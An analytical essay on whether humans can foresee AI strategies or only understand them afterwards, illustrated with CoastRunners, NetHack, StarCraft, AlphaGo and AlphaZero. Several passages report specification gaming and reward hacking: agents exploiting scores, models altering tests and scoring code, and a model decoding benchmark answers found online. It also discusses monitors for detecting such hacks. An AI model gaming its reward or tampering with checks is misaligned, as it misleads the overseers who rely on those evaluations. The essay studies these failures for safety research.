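# Foreseeing an AI's strategy versus understanding it afterwards

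## Two claims about human understanding of AI strategies

AI systems that learn by trial and error often reach high scores in ways that surprise the people who built them. People disagree about how far such behaviour is within human grasp, partly because the phrase can mean either that humans could have worked out in advance what the system would do or that they can make sense of it afterwards. The two meanings lead to different answers in one of the field's best-known cases, which involves a boat in a video game.

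*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a software agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people think the goal is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movements to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way on the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

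Clark and Amodei called this behaviour unexpected because they had "assumed the score the player earned would reflect the informal goal" of finishing. Yet the explanation is short and requires no background in machine learning. The points come from targets that reappear, so circling past three of them scores more than finishing the race. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalled that when Amodei found the behaviour, he loved the boat because it "explains the safety problem".

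### Basic terms

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, a scorer returns a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. For the boat, the reward was the game's score. A training environment consists of the task, the tools and the scorer used in this training. Here it was the game, with its course, controls and points. A rollout is one recorded attempt at the task, such as a single run of the boat.

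A strategy is the course of action by which an AI system reaches a high score or a goal, described at a stated level of detail. "Circle in the lagoon and hit three targets as they reappear" describes the boat's strategy at one level of detail. A list of every steering command would describe it in more detail, and "collect points without finishing" would describe it in less. The word covers both welcome and unwelcome behaviour.

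Specification gaming is an unwelcome kind of AI strategy. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Victoria Krakovna's 2018 post *Specification gaming examples in AI*, which opened a public catalogue of such cases, limits the term to clear hacks and excludes solutions that are merely poor, so a boat that steers badly and finishes last would not count.

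Reward hacking is specification gaming by a system trained on a reward signal, though usage varies. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for what models learn during training and studies specification gaming in models already in use. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) links reward hacking to exploitation of the reward signal or the evaluation mechanism. The boat's behaviour fits all of these definitions.

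Retellings of the boat example differ on what the points were. Krakovna and colleagues describe them as a shaping reward, meaning extra reward that guides an agent on the way to the real goal. According to OpenAI's own account, they were the game's ordinary score. So the researchers' mistake was to trust a scoring rule that somebody else had written for human players, without examining it as a target for an optimiser.

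### The anticipation claim and the legibility claim

The *anticipation claim* is that humans could foresee an AI's strategy before the AI produces it. The *legibility claim* is that humans can understand an AI's strategy once someone shows it to them.

The two claims are easy to confuse. In the preamble to his speech, Clark wrote of something complex inside today's systems that people can "neither fully explain or predict". He had the inner workings in mind more than any particular strategy, but his phrase joins two failures that bear on different claims. A failure to predict counts against the anticipation claim, while a failure to explain counts against the legibility claim. In the boat example, people failed to predict the strategy but could easily explain it afterwards.

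Some writers distinguish between the two claims. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) defines unpredictability as the inability to predict precisely and consistently which specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if we know its final goals. The paper adds that this "is related but is not the same as unexplainability and incomprehensibility". It also quotes a proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

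The proof is weaker than it looks because it rules out, at most, predicting *everything* such a system decides. People could still predict many of its decisions, and the paper itself acknowledges that statistical prediction can do better than chance. More importantly, the proof has no bearing on the legibility claim. Many students can follow a mathematical proof that they could never have found, and the argument does not rule out that people could likewise follow a smarter machine's strategy that they could never have found.

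### Three moments

The phrase "once someone shows it to them" leaves open when the showing happens. The life of a strategy has three moments that matter.

*Before the search*, the developers have a task, a set of tools and a scorer, but no AI has yet looked for a way to score well. The anticipation claim covers only this stage, when people can rely on just the set-up and their experience of similar ones.

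*Before the action*, the AI has produced a strategy that nobody has carried out yet, such as a written plan, a program that has not run, or an unbuilt design. Review before action means examining the strategy at this stage, when the reviewer can still reject it.

*After the action*, people have a record of what the system did, such as a rollout or a log, and can see its effects. They can learn from these and change the next version, but it is too late to prevent the action.

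Anyone who defends the legibility claim should specify whether people can understand a strategy before the AI acts on it or only afterwards. Understanding it beforehand gives them a chance to veto it, while understanding it afterwards only lets them review what happened. The opportunity for a veto depends partly on the kind of system. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) contrasts systems that only output a recommendation to a human user with systems that directly control something, such as an industrial process. A person can reject a recommendation before anyone acts on it, but direct control may leave no time to intervene, and the paper warns that humans may be unable to correct or oversee the resulting harms.

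The two later moments also differ in what the viewer knows. After the action, she knows whether the strategy worked, which is a large hint. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, a page by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, illustrates the difference with an air conditioner. Someone in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house might well understand running cold river water over nearby surfaces. If they saw a sketch of an air conditioner, with no demonstration or explanation, they would not recognise it as a good solution, because they don't know the physics that makes it work. Yudkowsky uses "strong cognitive uncontainability" for cases where people would not recognise an agent's strategy as successful even if they saw it in advance. Once the machine is running, the same person can at least feel that the room is cooler, and a teacher could explain the physics. So people can come to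 understand a strategy after the action even if they could not understand it before. The example is a thought experiment and does not show how often real AI strategies are like this.

"Carried out" is also ambiguous, because a system can carry out the same strategy first in a test and later in the world. OpenAI's researchers understood the CoastRunners boat's strategy only after the boat had used it in a game, but before any real boat had done so. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers, observe that the simplest specification failures usually become obvious well before deployment. They worry about subtle, slow failures that may show only over long periods or at large scale. Test runs don't reveal failures of that kind early, so people first recognize them after they have caused harm.

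Understanding a strategy afterwards also requires someone to look at the AI's behaviour. Dharna and colleagues describe a case from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which researchers trained teams of agents to fight small battles in the game StarCraft II. Rewards were rising, so the researchers thought training was going as planned. When they watched the agents play, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them, which handed their units over to the game's own fairly competent built-in player. The strategy was easy to understand from the behaviour, but at first the researchers had looked only at the rewards.

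### Four combinations

Whether people foresaw a strategy and whether they understand it are separate questions, which gives four combinations.

| | Understood once seen | Not understood once seen |
|---|---|---|
| **Foreseen** | A toy boat race whose known loophole lets an agent collect points on a single tile | A beginner rightly expects a chess engine to win, and cannot say afterwards why its moves worked |
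| **Not foreseen** | The CoastRunners boat circling in its lagoon | A training adversary that told two agents apart by a mechanism its designers never fully determined |

The toy boat race comes from Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test tasks from the AI laboratory DeepMind. Each task has a reward that the agent sees and a hidden measure of what the designers want. In the boat race, the agent loses 1 point for every step and earns 3 for entering an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. It can therefore step on and off one tile, losing 2 points and earning 3 each time, without ever going round the track. Leike and colleagues wrote that failure on tasks of this type "is to be expected", since the algorithms they tested had no mechanism for avoiding it. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026)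 supports this prediction, reporting that an agent trained on the visible reward alone discovers the exploit by itself. The prediction took only modest foresight, though, because the designers already knew about CoastRunners and had deliberately built the gap between reward and intention into the task.

The chess cell is the hardest to fill accurately. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that people may be confident about the outcome a more capable system will achieve while growing less certain how it will get there. That is true of the beginner and the engine, but the beginner foresees only the result, which is a strategy only at the coarsest level of description. She could learn the exact moves in advance by running a copy of the engine, but then the copy would have done the search and she would be reviewing its output.

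The adversary belongs to PAIRED, a training method from 2020 that Dharna and colleagues describe. The adversary sets challenges for two other agents and earns reward when one, its partner, does well and the other does badly. In a robotics version, it controlled physical forces and appeared to apply noticeably stronger ones to the agent it was supposed to be teaching. The reward explains why it would do this, but it is unclear how it recognised which agent it was facing. The researchers guess that the two agents had drifted into different situations, which allowed the adversary to tell them apart.

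A case can also change cells with time. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played the now famous Move 37 in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Players conventionally make that type of move on the third or fourth line of the board, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. David Silver, who was with the DeepMind team in Seoul, recalls in Dharna and colleagues' collection that Go players suspected the operator had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, who was watching in London with people who had helped to build the program, remembers that they spent an hour or two trying to work out what its plan could be. Silver says the idea is now part of ordinary Go knowledge. The case therefore belonged in the bottom right cell of the table on the day of the game, but now belongs in the cell to its left.

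### Errors in both directions

Understanding an AI's strategy afterwards doesn't show that people could have foreseen it. People who confuse the two claims can be falsely reassured by the argument that every known case of an AI gaming its task turned out to have a simple explanation, so nothing mysterious is going on and careful people can stay ahead of it.

An incident in NetHack, a dungeon game that researchers use as a training environment, shows that being able to understand a strategy afterwards is little evidence that people could have foreseen it. In 2024 Klissarov and colleagues, whose work Dharna and colleagues retell, trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. It succeeded 40 percent of the time, far more often than they had expected. The agent was staying on the first level and eating a mould that causes hallucinations, so that monsters changed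 their appearance at random until one looked like the Oracle and the scorer registered success. The trick is easy to understand once explained, but the researchers did not foresee it, even though their field had been telling the story of the boat for years. Earlier algorithms in the same environment had not found the trick either, so their clean record was no guide to what this agent would do. The likely reason nobody foresaw it is that the faulty assumptions behind such failures are often, as Krakovna and colleagues write, "details that simply never occurred to the designer". People can understand the strategy afterwards because the explanation includes the detail they had not thought of before the search.

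The opposite, alarmist error is to conclude that humans cannot understand an AI's strategy because nobody foresaw it. The boat example disproves this as a general rule, since nobody at OpenAI foresaw the boat's strategy but everybody understood it at once.

The alarmed argument has a further gap, because the anticipation claim is about what humans *could* foresee, and "nobody saw it coming" covers only what they did foresee. Clark and Amodei describe an assumption, not a failed search for loopholes in CoastRunners. Amodei already knew this general type of failure. Earlier the same year, he and colleagues had written at length about reward hacking, with the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for cleaning up messes and so makes more messes to clean. That behavior is similar to a boat waiting for its targets to come back. We can't know now whether someone with that example in mind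 and a map of the course would have thought of the lagoon, since everyone who might try has heard the answer.

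## What counts as foreseeing a strategy

Whether someone thinking of the cleaning robot could have foreseen the boat's behaviour in the lagoon depends on how much of it she had to predict correctly. To count as foresight, a prediction need not include every steering command, but it must be more specific than "the agent might do something odd". Predictions about an AI system fall into five grades, according to what the forecaster predicts.

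| Grade | What the forecaster predicts | The CoastRunners boat |
|---|---|---|
| Exact actions | Each move or command | Not predicted |
| Concrete strategy | The course of action, in enough detail to recognise it later | Not predicted |
| Failure class | The general type of failure | Predicted for AI systems in general |
| Outcome | The result, whatever the route | A high score came true, a finished race did not |
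| Frequency or timing | How often a known failure will occur, or when | No forecast |

The CoastRunners boat shows how a prediction can succeed at one grade and fail at another. Amodei and his co-authors described reward hacking in June 2016, yet that December OpenAI reported that it had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games. Amodei's team knew about this class of failure but still trusted the game's score.

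For some systems, it makes sense to aim only for the coarser grades of foresight. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that people want novel output from generative models, so it makes more sense to predict the models' performance or safety than their full behaviour.

Frequency needs its own grade because people can know a failure well and still misjudge how often it will happen. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 reward-hacked in 0.7 percent of runs on one collection of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another. On one task it did so in every run. METR suggests the rate was higher on the second collection because the model could see the whole scoring function, but adds that those tasks may have been harder. Someone who knew only that models like o3 reward-hack could not have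 predicted these rates.

### The argument from Vinge and Yudkowsky

The best-known argument that we can't predict a smarter agent began as a remark about fiction. Arbital's *Vinge's Law* quotes the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. His editor told him, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Yudkowsky rephrased this as a rule that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors.

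Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the idea to Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov.

1. Suppose a person can predict the exact move Deep Blue will make in every position.
2. Anyone who knows the move can play it.
3. She can therefore play at least as well as Deep Blue.
4. But Deep Blue plays better than she does.
5. So she cannot predict its every move.

The argument is sound for chess, but it holds only when knowing an action is enough to perform it, which is true of moving a chess piece but not of running as fast as a sprinter. It also requires that nobody has worked out perfect play, because a person who knew the best move in every position could not be outplayed.

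Whether a person can foresee a strategy also depends on time and tools. A reader commenting on the Arbital page objected that a person could in principle carry out Deep Blue's computations on paper and so predict its moves. That would take an impractically long time, and the principle covers only prediction "without machine aid". Still, the objection shows that the argument is about what people can predict within a practical time limit. Novelists use the same difference in time when they spend months on a puzzle that a character solves in seconds.

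Finally, the conclusion is about *every* move. Even a beginner can often guess that the program will recapture a piece.

The argument does not rule out foreseeing the outcome. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew it would try to win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes how, as a program gets stronger, we become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of their outcome.

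A forecaster can predict how a chess game will end without being able to predict the moves. Arbital explains how with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, the forecaster assigns a probability to every legal option, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. Her forecast for the next move is therefore the same for both players, yet she expects RandomBlue to play far worse. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she concludes that the move is probably good for a reason she missed, but if RandomBlue makes the same move, she concludes that it is probably a blunder. She is confident in Deep Blue because she knows that it chooses moves by whether they help it win.

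In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky explains what someone must know to predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. In his example, a friend drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive because he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the city. This counts as a prediction because it could turn out to be false.

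OpenAI's team was right to expect a competent agent but wrong about what it would aim for. They expected the boat to head for the finishing line, and it went after points instead. For systems that learn from reward, "it will score highly" is therefore a safer prediction than "it will do what we meant the score to measure". But the first prediction is less useful, because it fits racing and circling equally well.

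### Surprises from less able systems

Vinge's argument applies only when the system is better than the forecaster, and the CoastRunners boat hardly was. It outscored human players, but most of them were presumably trying to win a race, and METR points out that the agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented. The argument might rule out predicting the boat's precise steering, but it gives no reason to think people could not have foreseen the lagoon strategy.

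Yudkowsky explains cases like this differently. In Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an AI is cognitively uncontainable in a domain when we cannot effectively imagine or search all its options there. This may be because the AI is smarter than we are. But Arbital adds that a system less capable than a human overall can still surprise us, because it searches a part of the space that humans handle badly. On this view, most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit the second pattern. For example, the NetHack agent that ate hallucinogenic mould did not need to be smarter than the researchers to try something they had not considered.

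Whether people can hold all the options in mind also depends on the domain. Arbital calls a domain rich if more computing power keeps yielding better solutions. Tic-tac-toe is the opposite extreme. A person who knows the basic strategies can always force at least a draw, even against a perfect machine. She cannot predict every move, because all nine opening squares lead to a draw with perfect play and the machine might choose any of them, but she can list every option in advance.

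That holds only if the machine is confined to the board. Yudkowsky imagines a tic-tac-toe program that gets access to the internet and pays a bystander to attack its opponent. The scenario is fanciful, but Amodei and colleagues made a similar point about ordinary training. Any reward, even the score in a board game, has to be computed somewhere, so an agent that can act broadly enough could tamper with whatever computes it. METR later saw models modify tests and scoring code instead of solving the task. A designer who lists every legal move may therefore still miss ways the agent could interfere with the scorer.

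### Yampolskiy's impossibility argument

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives a more sweeping version of Vinge's argument. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents it as a proof by contradiction, which *On Controllability of AI* quotes: anyone who could predict a superintelligence's decisions would be as smart as it is.

Yampolskiy's argument assumes that a person who makes the same decisions as a system is as smart as the system. This is doubtful, because someone who reads the system's decisions off a slow simulation would match all of them without being able to reach them quickly or unaided. Yampolskiy could reply that he means prediction by human thought alone, but then his result does not cover people who use machines to make their predictions.

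Even with that premise, the proof shows at most that predicting *every* decision is impossible. It doesn't show which decisions can't be predicted, or whether they will be the dangerous ones.

Yampolskiy supports the proof with general results from computer science. Rice's theorem rules out any single method that can decide, for every possible program, whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. But it doesn't rule out analysing a particular program, and developers need to know about only one at a time. He also cites Stephen Wolfram's claim that some complex programs can be predicted only by running them, but people can still do that in a test.

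Yampolskiy's survey of what people can predict includes work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some physical processes can be predicted in coarse terms even though there is no shortcut to predicting their fine detail. That matches the grades in the table. Yampolskiy's argument counts against predicting exact actions but leaves open whether people can predict a failure class or an outcome.

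### How often a careful designer misses something

A designer who could foresee each loophole separately may still fail to foresee them all. Suppose a training environment contains *n* loopholes, and she foresees each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. She foresees them all with probability *p*^*n*, so the chance that she misses at least one is 1 − *p*^*n*. With 50 loopholes and a 95 percent chance of foreseeing each, she has about a 92 percent chance of missing at least one.

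On average this designer finds 47.5 of the 50 loopholes. She can truthfully say that she foresaw nearly all of them, even though she will nearly always miss at least one. To cut the chance of missing any to 5 percent, she would have to find each loophole with a probability of about 99.9 percent.

A missed loophole does no harm if the agent misses it too. If the agent finds each remaining loophole half the time, again independently, the chance that it finds at least one falls from 92 to about 72 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows the real values of *n* and *p* for a serious training environment. But the problem does occur in practice: METR tested its tasks on humans and AI agents, partly to make the tasks robust to cheating, and later models still found loopholes.

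Independence is the least realistic assumption. One overlooked detail can open several loopholes, and a designer who thinks of one trick will probably think of similar ones. Suppose the 50 loopholes fall into five groups of ten, and she finds either all of a group or none of it. The chance of missing at least one loophole drops to 1 − 0.95^5, about 23 percent. If she finds either all 50 or none, it is only 5 percent. The average number missed is still 2.5 in each case, so she misses more when she does miss something. Dependence may also raise the chance of missing at least one above 92 percent, if time spent on one loophole is taken from another.

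Adding reviewers helps less when they share blind spots. A second reviewer who is just as good and works independently would cut the chance that a loophole gets through from 92 to about 12 percent, but one with exactly the same blind spots would not reduce it at all. Amodei and colleagues had a similar worry about combining several reward functions to make gaming harder, since some bad behaviours might fool all of them.

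METR searched finished runs for reward hacking, and on one set of runs it compared an AI monitor with a simple check for unusually high scores. Of the five cases found, both methods caught two, only the monitor caught another two, and only the score check caught the fifth. METR concluded that its counts might be significant underestimates, even though it had full records of the runs, which a designer looking for loopholes before training does not have.

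### What a fair test requires

A fair test of foresight needs a prediction recorded before the search began. Without one, people who already know the answer have to guess what they would have predicted.

The prediction must also be specific enough to fail. "Some agent will game some score" has no deadline and can hardly turn out false. A forecaster should also do better than someone who spreads the odds evenly, because being well calibrated isn't enough. Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, events given a 5 percent chance happen 5 percent of the time. Arbital notes that if Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, a person who knows nothing about chess is sure to be calibrated if she gives each move 5 percent.

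False alarms have to count as well, because a long enough list of predictions will include almost any strategy. Suppose a designer lists 40 loopholes, and the agent uses three, two of which are on her list. She foresaw two-thirds of the loopholes the agent used, but it used none of the other 38 she listed. Some of those 38 may be real loopholes that this agent didn't find, and a fair count would separate them from loopholes that never existed.

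Someone must also decide beforehand what will count as a correct prediction, because a forecaster's score could depend on it. For example, METR describes runs in which a model tried to read the answers to a coding contest, wrongly believing they were available. METR counted this as reward hacking but admitted that it was unclear whether looking for answers that do not exist is cheating.

### *Concrete Problems* as a prediction

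*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) does well on the first requirement, because it appeared before nearly all the cases that people now cite and was meant to look ahead. Google Research's announcement of the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), called the paper's five problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems".

The failure class was not new, however. Amodei and colleagues generalised from earlier surprises, including a circuit that was supposed to keep time but evolved into a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. Their contribution was to argue that such cases had common causes and were more than a series of individual blunders. They listed six:

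- The agent sees only part of what the designer cares about.
- Complicated systems offer more openings for a hack.
- A learned measure of an abstract goal can go badly wrong on unusual inputs.
- A measure that normally tracks success stops doing so when an agent optimises it hard.
- A feedback loop amplifies one part of the objective until it drowns out the rest.
- The agent can tamper with whatever computes its reward.

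The concrete strategies in the 2016 paper are mostly illustrations. For example, a cleaning robot closes its eyes so that it sees no mess, or pours bleach down the drain because its reward depends on how much bleach it uses. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a review for the research institute MIRI, collects later cases, including two strategies that the 2016 paper doesn't name. In one, a model identified the benchmark it was taking, then found and decoded the answers online. In the other, coding agents retrieved known solutions instead of deriving their own.

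The listed causes fit some of the later cases better than others. Tampering with scoring code clearly fits the last cause. Looking up the answers is harder to place, except under the remark that complicated systems offer more openings, which would fit almost any exploit. The paper therefore counts as a successful prediction of a failure class, but parts of it are so broad that they could hardly have been wrong. It also gave no probabilities, so nobody can score its false alarms.

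The paper also predicted that reward hacking would probably become more common as agents and environments grew more complex. Rogero finds mixed evidence on the related question of whether more capable models do it more often. A report from the coding company Cursor found that they generally do, with OpenAI's GPT models as an exception. One benchmark found the same pattern except among Claude models, while another found the opposite. These comparisons don't settle the original forecast, because they vary the models, and the forecast was also about environments. But they show that reward hacking could appear as predicted without its frequency following a simple trend.

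### Does an automated search count as human foresight?

Amodei and colleagues suggested that other machine learning systems could help test for reward hacks. If such a system finds a loophole before training begins, did humans foresee it?

*PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting when language models will answer correctly, defines unpredictability as the smallest expected error that any predictor in a given family can achieve with given resources. The predictors can themselves be AI models, as long as they do not see the answers of the model they are predicting. This definition makes predictability relative to the predictor, so a team with a large computer may be able to predict a system that an unaided person could not predict in an afternoon.

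The anticipation claim is about whether humans can foresee a strategy before any AI has searched for a way to score well. An automated search counts as an AI searching, so when it finds a loophole, the people who read its report are understanding a strategy that a machine found, which supports the legibility claim. A person who suspects a particular weakness and uses a program to check it has foreseen the strategy, since the idea was hers.

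A developer who wants to fix loopholes needs the searching system to find the ones that the later agent will find, and it hardly matters to them who deserves the credit. A weaker searcher may miss some of these loopholes. Earlier algorithms in NetHack never found the mould trick, and METR's trials with AI agents did not expose every loophole that newer models later used.

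## What counts as understanding a strategy once it is shown

Someone who reads about a loophole that an automated search found may understand it fully, or may learn only that it works. The legibility claim therefore needs grades, as the anticipation claim did. A viewer who watches a recording of the CoastRunners boat can understand it in four ways:

- *Judging the result.* She sees that the boat never finishes the race, so the result violates the designers' intent.
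- *Following the steps.* She can describe how the boat circles and hits three targets as they reappear.
- *Knowing why the steps work.* She knows that the game gives points for targets and none for progress round the course.
- *Using the idea in a new case.* She can spot another game in which an agent could collect points in a loop.

For a welcome strategy, judging the result means seeing that it does what the designers wanted.

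People usually reach all four grades with the boat, but it is possible to reach some without the others. In the StarCraft case, anyone watching could see the agents run out of the area. To know why this raised the reward, a viewer also had to know that the game's built-in player would take over their units. A person can also use a method without knowing why it works, as many people do when they multiply long numbers on paper.

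Judging the result is sometimes the hardest part. A viewer can see in seconds that a boat is going in circles, but it may take years to find out whether a pension plan served its members well.

### Strategies that people would not recognise

Strong cognitive uncontainability comes from missing facts. In Arbital's example, even a very clever person in the 11th century could study a sketch of an air conditioner for a long time without seeing the point.

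The missing facts fit into a few sentences. A liquid takes in heat when it evaporates, which is why wet skin feels cold. Compressing a gas makes it hotter. An air conditioner lets a liquid evaporate in pipes inside the house, where it takes heat from the room. The machine then compresses the vapour until the vapour is hotter than the outside air, so the heat flows outdoors. A patient teacher could probably explain this to the 11th-century viewer, who could test the first fact by wetting his own skin.

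"Beyond human understanding" can therefore mean two things. A strategy is *unrecognisable* if people who saw it beforehand would not realise that it would work. It is *unteachable* if people would not understand it even after a demonstration and an explanation. Strong cognitive uncontainability means only that a strategy is unrecognisable. The air conditioner is unrecognisable to the 11th-century viewer but not unteachable. It is both to a chimpanzee. The animal can enjoy the cool room, but nobody knows how to teach it why the room is cool.

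If people cannot recognise an AI's strategy, they cannot understand it before the AI acts unless the plan comes with an explanation. They could still understand it afterwards, unless the strategy is impossible to teach.

In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute gives reasons to think that some truths are unteachable. He points out that brains use a lot of energy, so evolution should have given us few mental abilities beyond those that helped our ancestors survive. If a complete science needs other abilities, we probably lack them. He adds a statistical argument, which he admits is crude. Every other species lacks the abilities needed to grasp physical reality fully, so we should expect humans to lack them too.

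Even if Wolpert is right that people cannot understand *everything*, this does not show that any particular AI strategy is out of reach. Yampolskiy's proof about prediction does not show this either. Wolpert mentions that human working memory holds only about seven items, but a person with a notebook can track far more. He accepts that culture and technology have extended human abilities, though he thinks that human language, and the mathematics people express in it, are themselves severely limited.

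It would be hard to show that a strategy is unteachable, because when one explanation fails, a better one might still succeed. The legibility claim is therefore almost impossible to refute unless somebody specifies who has to understand the strategy, how long they have and how to tell whether they have succeeded.

### Michie's test

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, proposed a way to tell in 1988. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) summarises his three criteria for machine learning:

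- *Weak:* the system predicts more accurately as it gets more data.
- *Strong:* it also states what it has learned in symbols, for example as explicit rules.
- *Ultra-strong:* it also teaches what it has learned to people, who then perform better than people who studied the data alone.

The ultra-strong criterion compares people who had the machine's help with people who did not. Without that comparison, there would be no way to tell whether an improvement came from the machine's help or from the examples alone.

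Stephen Muggleton and colleagues turned the criterion into a measurement in 2018. In their definition, which the survey quotes, the comprehensibility of a rule *P* for a group of people *S* is

*C*(*S*, *P*) = the average accuracy with which people from *S* classify new cases using *P*.

The people study the rule briefly and then work without seeing it again. The machine meets Michie's ultra-strong criterion when their accuracy, *C*(*S*, *P*), is greater than *D*(*S*), the accuracy of people from the same group who studied only the data.

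Muggleton and colleagues also ran an experiment that *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes as the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning. They used inductive logic programming, in which a computer learns rules in the form of logical statements. Participants could not reliably work out a relational concept from the training examples alone, but when given the definition the system had learned, they could apply it to new cases.

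The experiment tested whether people could use an idea in a new case. People can apply a rule correctly without knowing why it works, and the experiment did not test whether they knew. Its advantage is that it measured what people could do instead of relying on their feeling of having understood, which may be wrong.

A similar test would work for specification gaming. Researchers could show one group an exploit in one training environment, then ask them to find the same weakness in another. A second group would look for the weakness without having seen the exploit. If the first group did better, its members would have learned something they could use.

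### Learning from game-playing programs

When AlphaGo played Move 37, the experts knew the rules of Go and could see where the stone went, but they could not tell whether the move was good. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, write that people still discuss the move as an example of knowledge that only a machine has. But if the idea is now ordinary Go knowledge, as David Silver recalls, then it was always teachable and is no longer exclusive to machines.

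One famous move is weak evidence, because people remember the moves they came to appreciate. Schut and colleagues ran a more systematic test with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns that accompany a particular kind of plan, and called these patterns concepts. They kept a concept only if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but absent from human games, and another AI program could learn it from examples.

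Four grandmasters then took part in a study with three stages:

1. Each player solved puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again, this time with the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred.
3. The player solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
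|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the numbers are small. Each attempted 12 or 16 puzzles before the teaching and as many after it. Their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24, and the fourth player gained only one correct answer. The study also had no group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines, so it does not fully meet Michie's criterion. Some of the gain could have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the last stage.

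The players' comments are better evidence that they knew why the moves worked. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, then withdrew the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have moved it directly. The detour left a weakness near the enemy king. After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster called the move clever and explained how White could attack the advanced pawn. On puzzles about that concept, the same player's score rose from zero to two out of four.

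The teaching failed to convey another concept, which involved playing for space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the teaching, but missed the right move in a puzzle on the same concept afterwards. Even the first answer was only partly right, because the player overlooked an important queen move later in the plan. The scoring also gave players too little credit, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one, which counted as a wrong answer.

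Schut and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero's knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". Their results support this for some of the concepts they tested. But they had already discarded concepts that another AI program could not learn, and these may include the ones people would find hardest. They also gave the players a fixed amount of time, and suggest that more time might have produced deeper insights.

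Chess endgame tablebases are harder to learn from. A tablebase is a database that gives the result, with best play, of every position with a small number of pieces. A program builds it backwards, starting from every position that is already checkmate. It marks a position as won if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. It repeats this until it finds no more wins.

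Some of the wins in these tables take hundreds of moves. They are certain because the program has considered every reply, but experts cannot explain many of the moves. A grandmaster can play through the winning line and check that each alternative fails. If she asks why the king must go to a particular square, the only answer may be that every other move takes longer or throws away the win. That reason applies only to that position. She can follow the steps, but she doesn't know why they work in any useful sense and cannot win a new position without the table.

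A teacher could supply the few facts about heat that the 11th-century viewer lacked. The grandmaster already knows all the rules of chess, but she lacks a short reason that covers many positions. There may be no such reason, in which case a better teacher would not help her.

### When verification outruns understanding

Verification means establishing that a strategy works or is acceptable. A player can use a tablebase to verify that a line of play wins without gaining a general understanding of it. The 11th-century householder could verify that his room was cooler without knowing anything about compressed gas.

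Verification covers only the properties someone checked. A cooler room does not show that an air conditioner won't leak a harmful gas, and a person who doesn't know there is gas inside has no reason to check for leaks. Understanding helps people decide what else to verify. It doesn't replace verification, because an engineer can know exactly why a bridge should stand and still have made an arithmetic error.

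Mathematics now offers a large test of how much people can verify before they understand it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, from an unreleased model. The model produced them in an evaluation where it attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said it was also releasing versions of many proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

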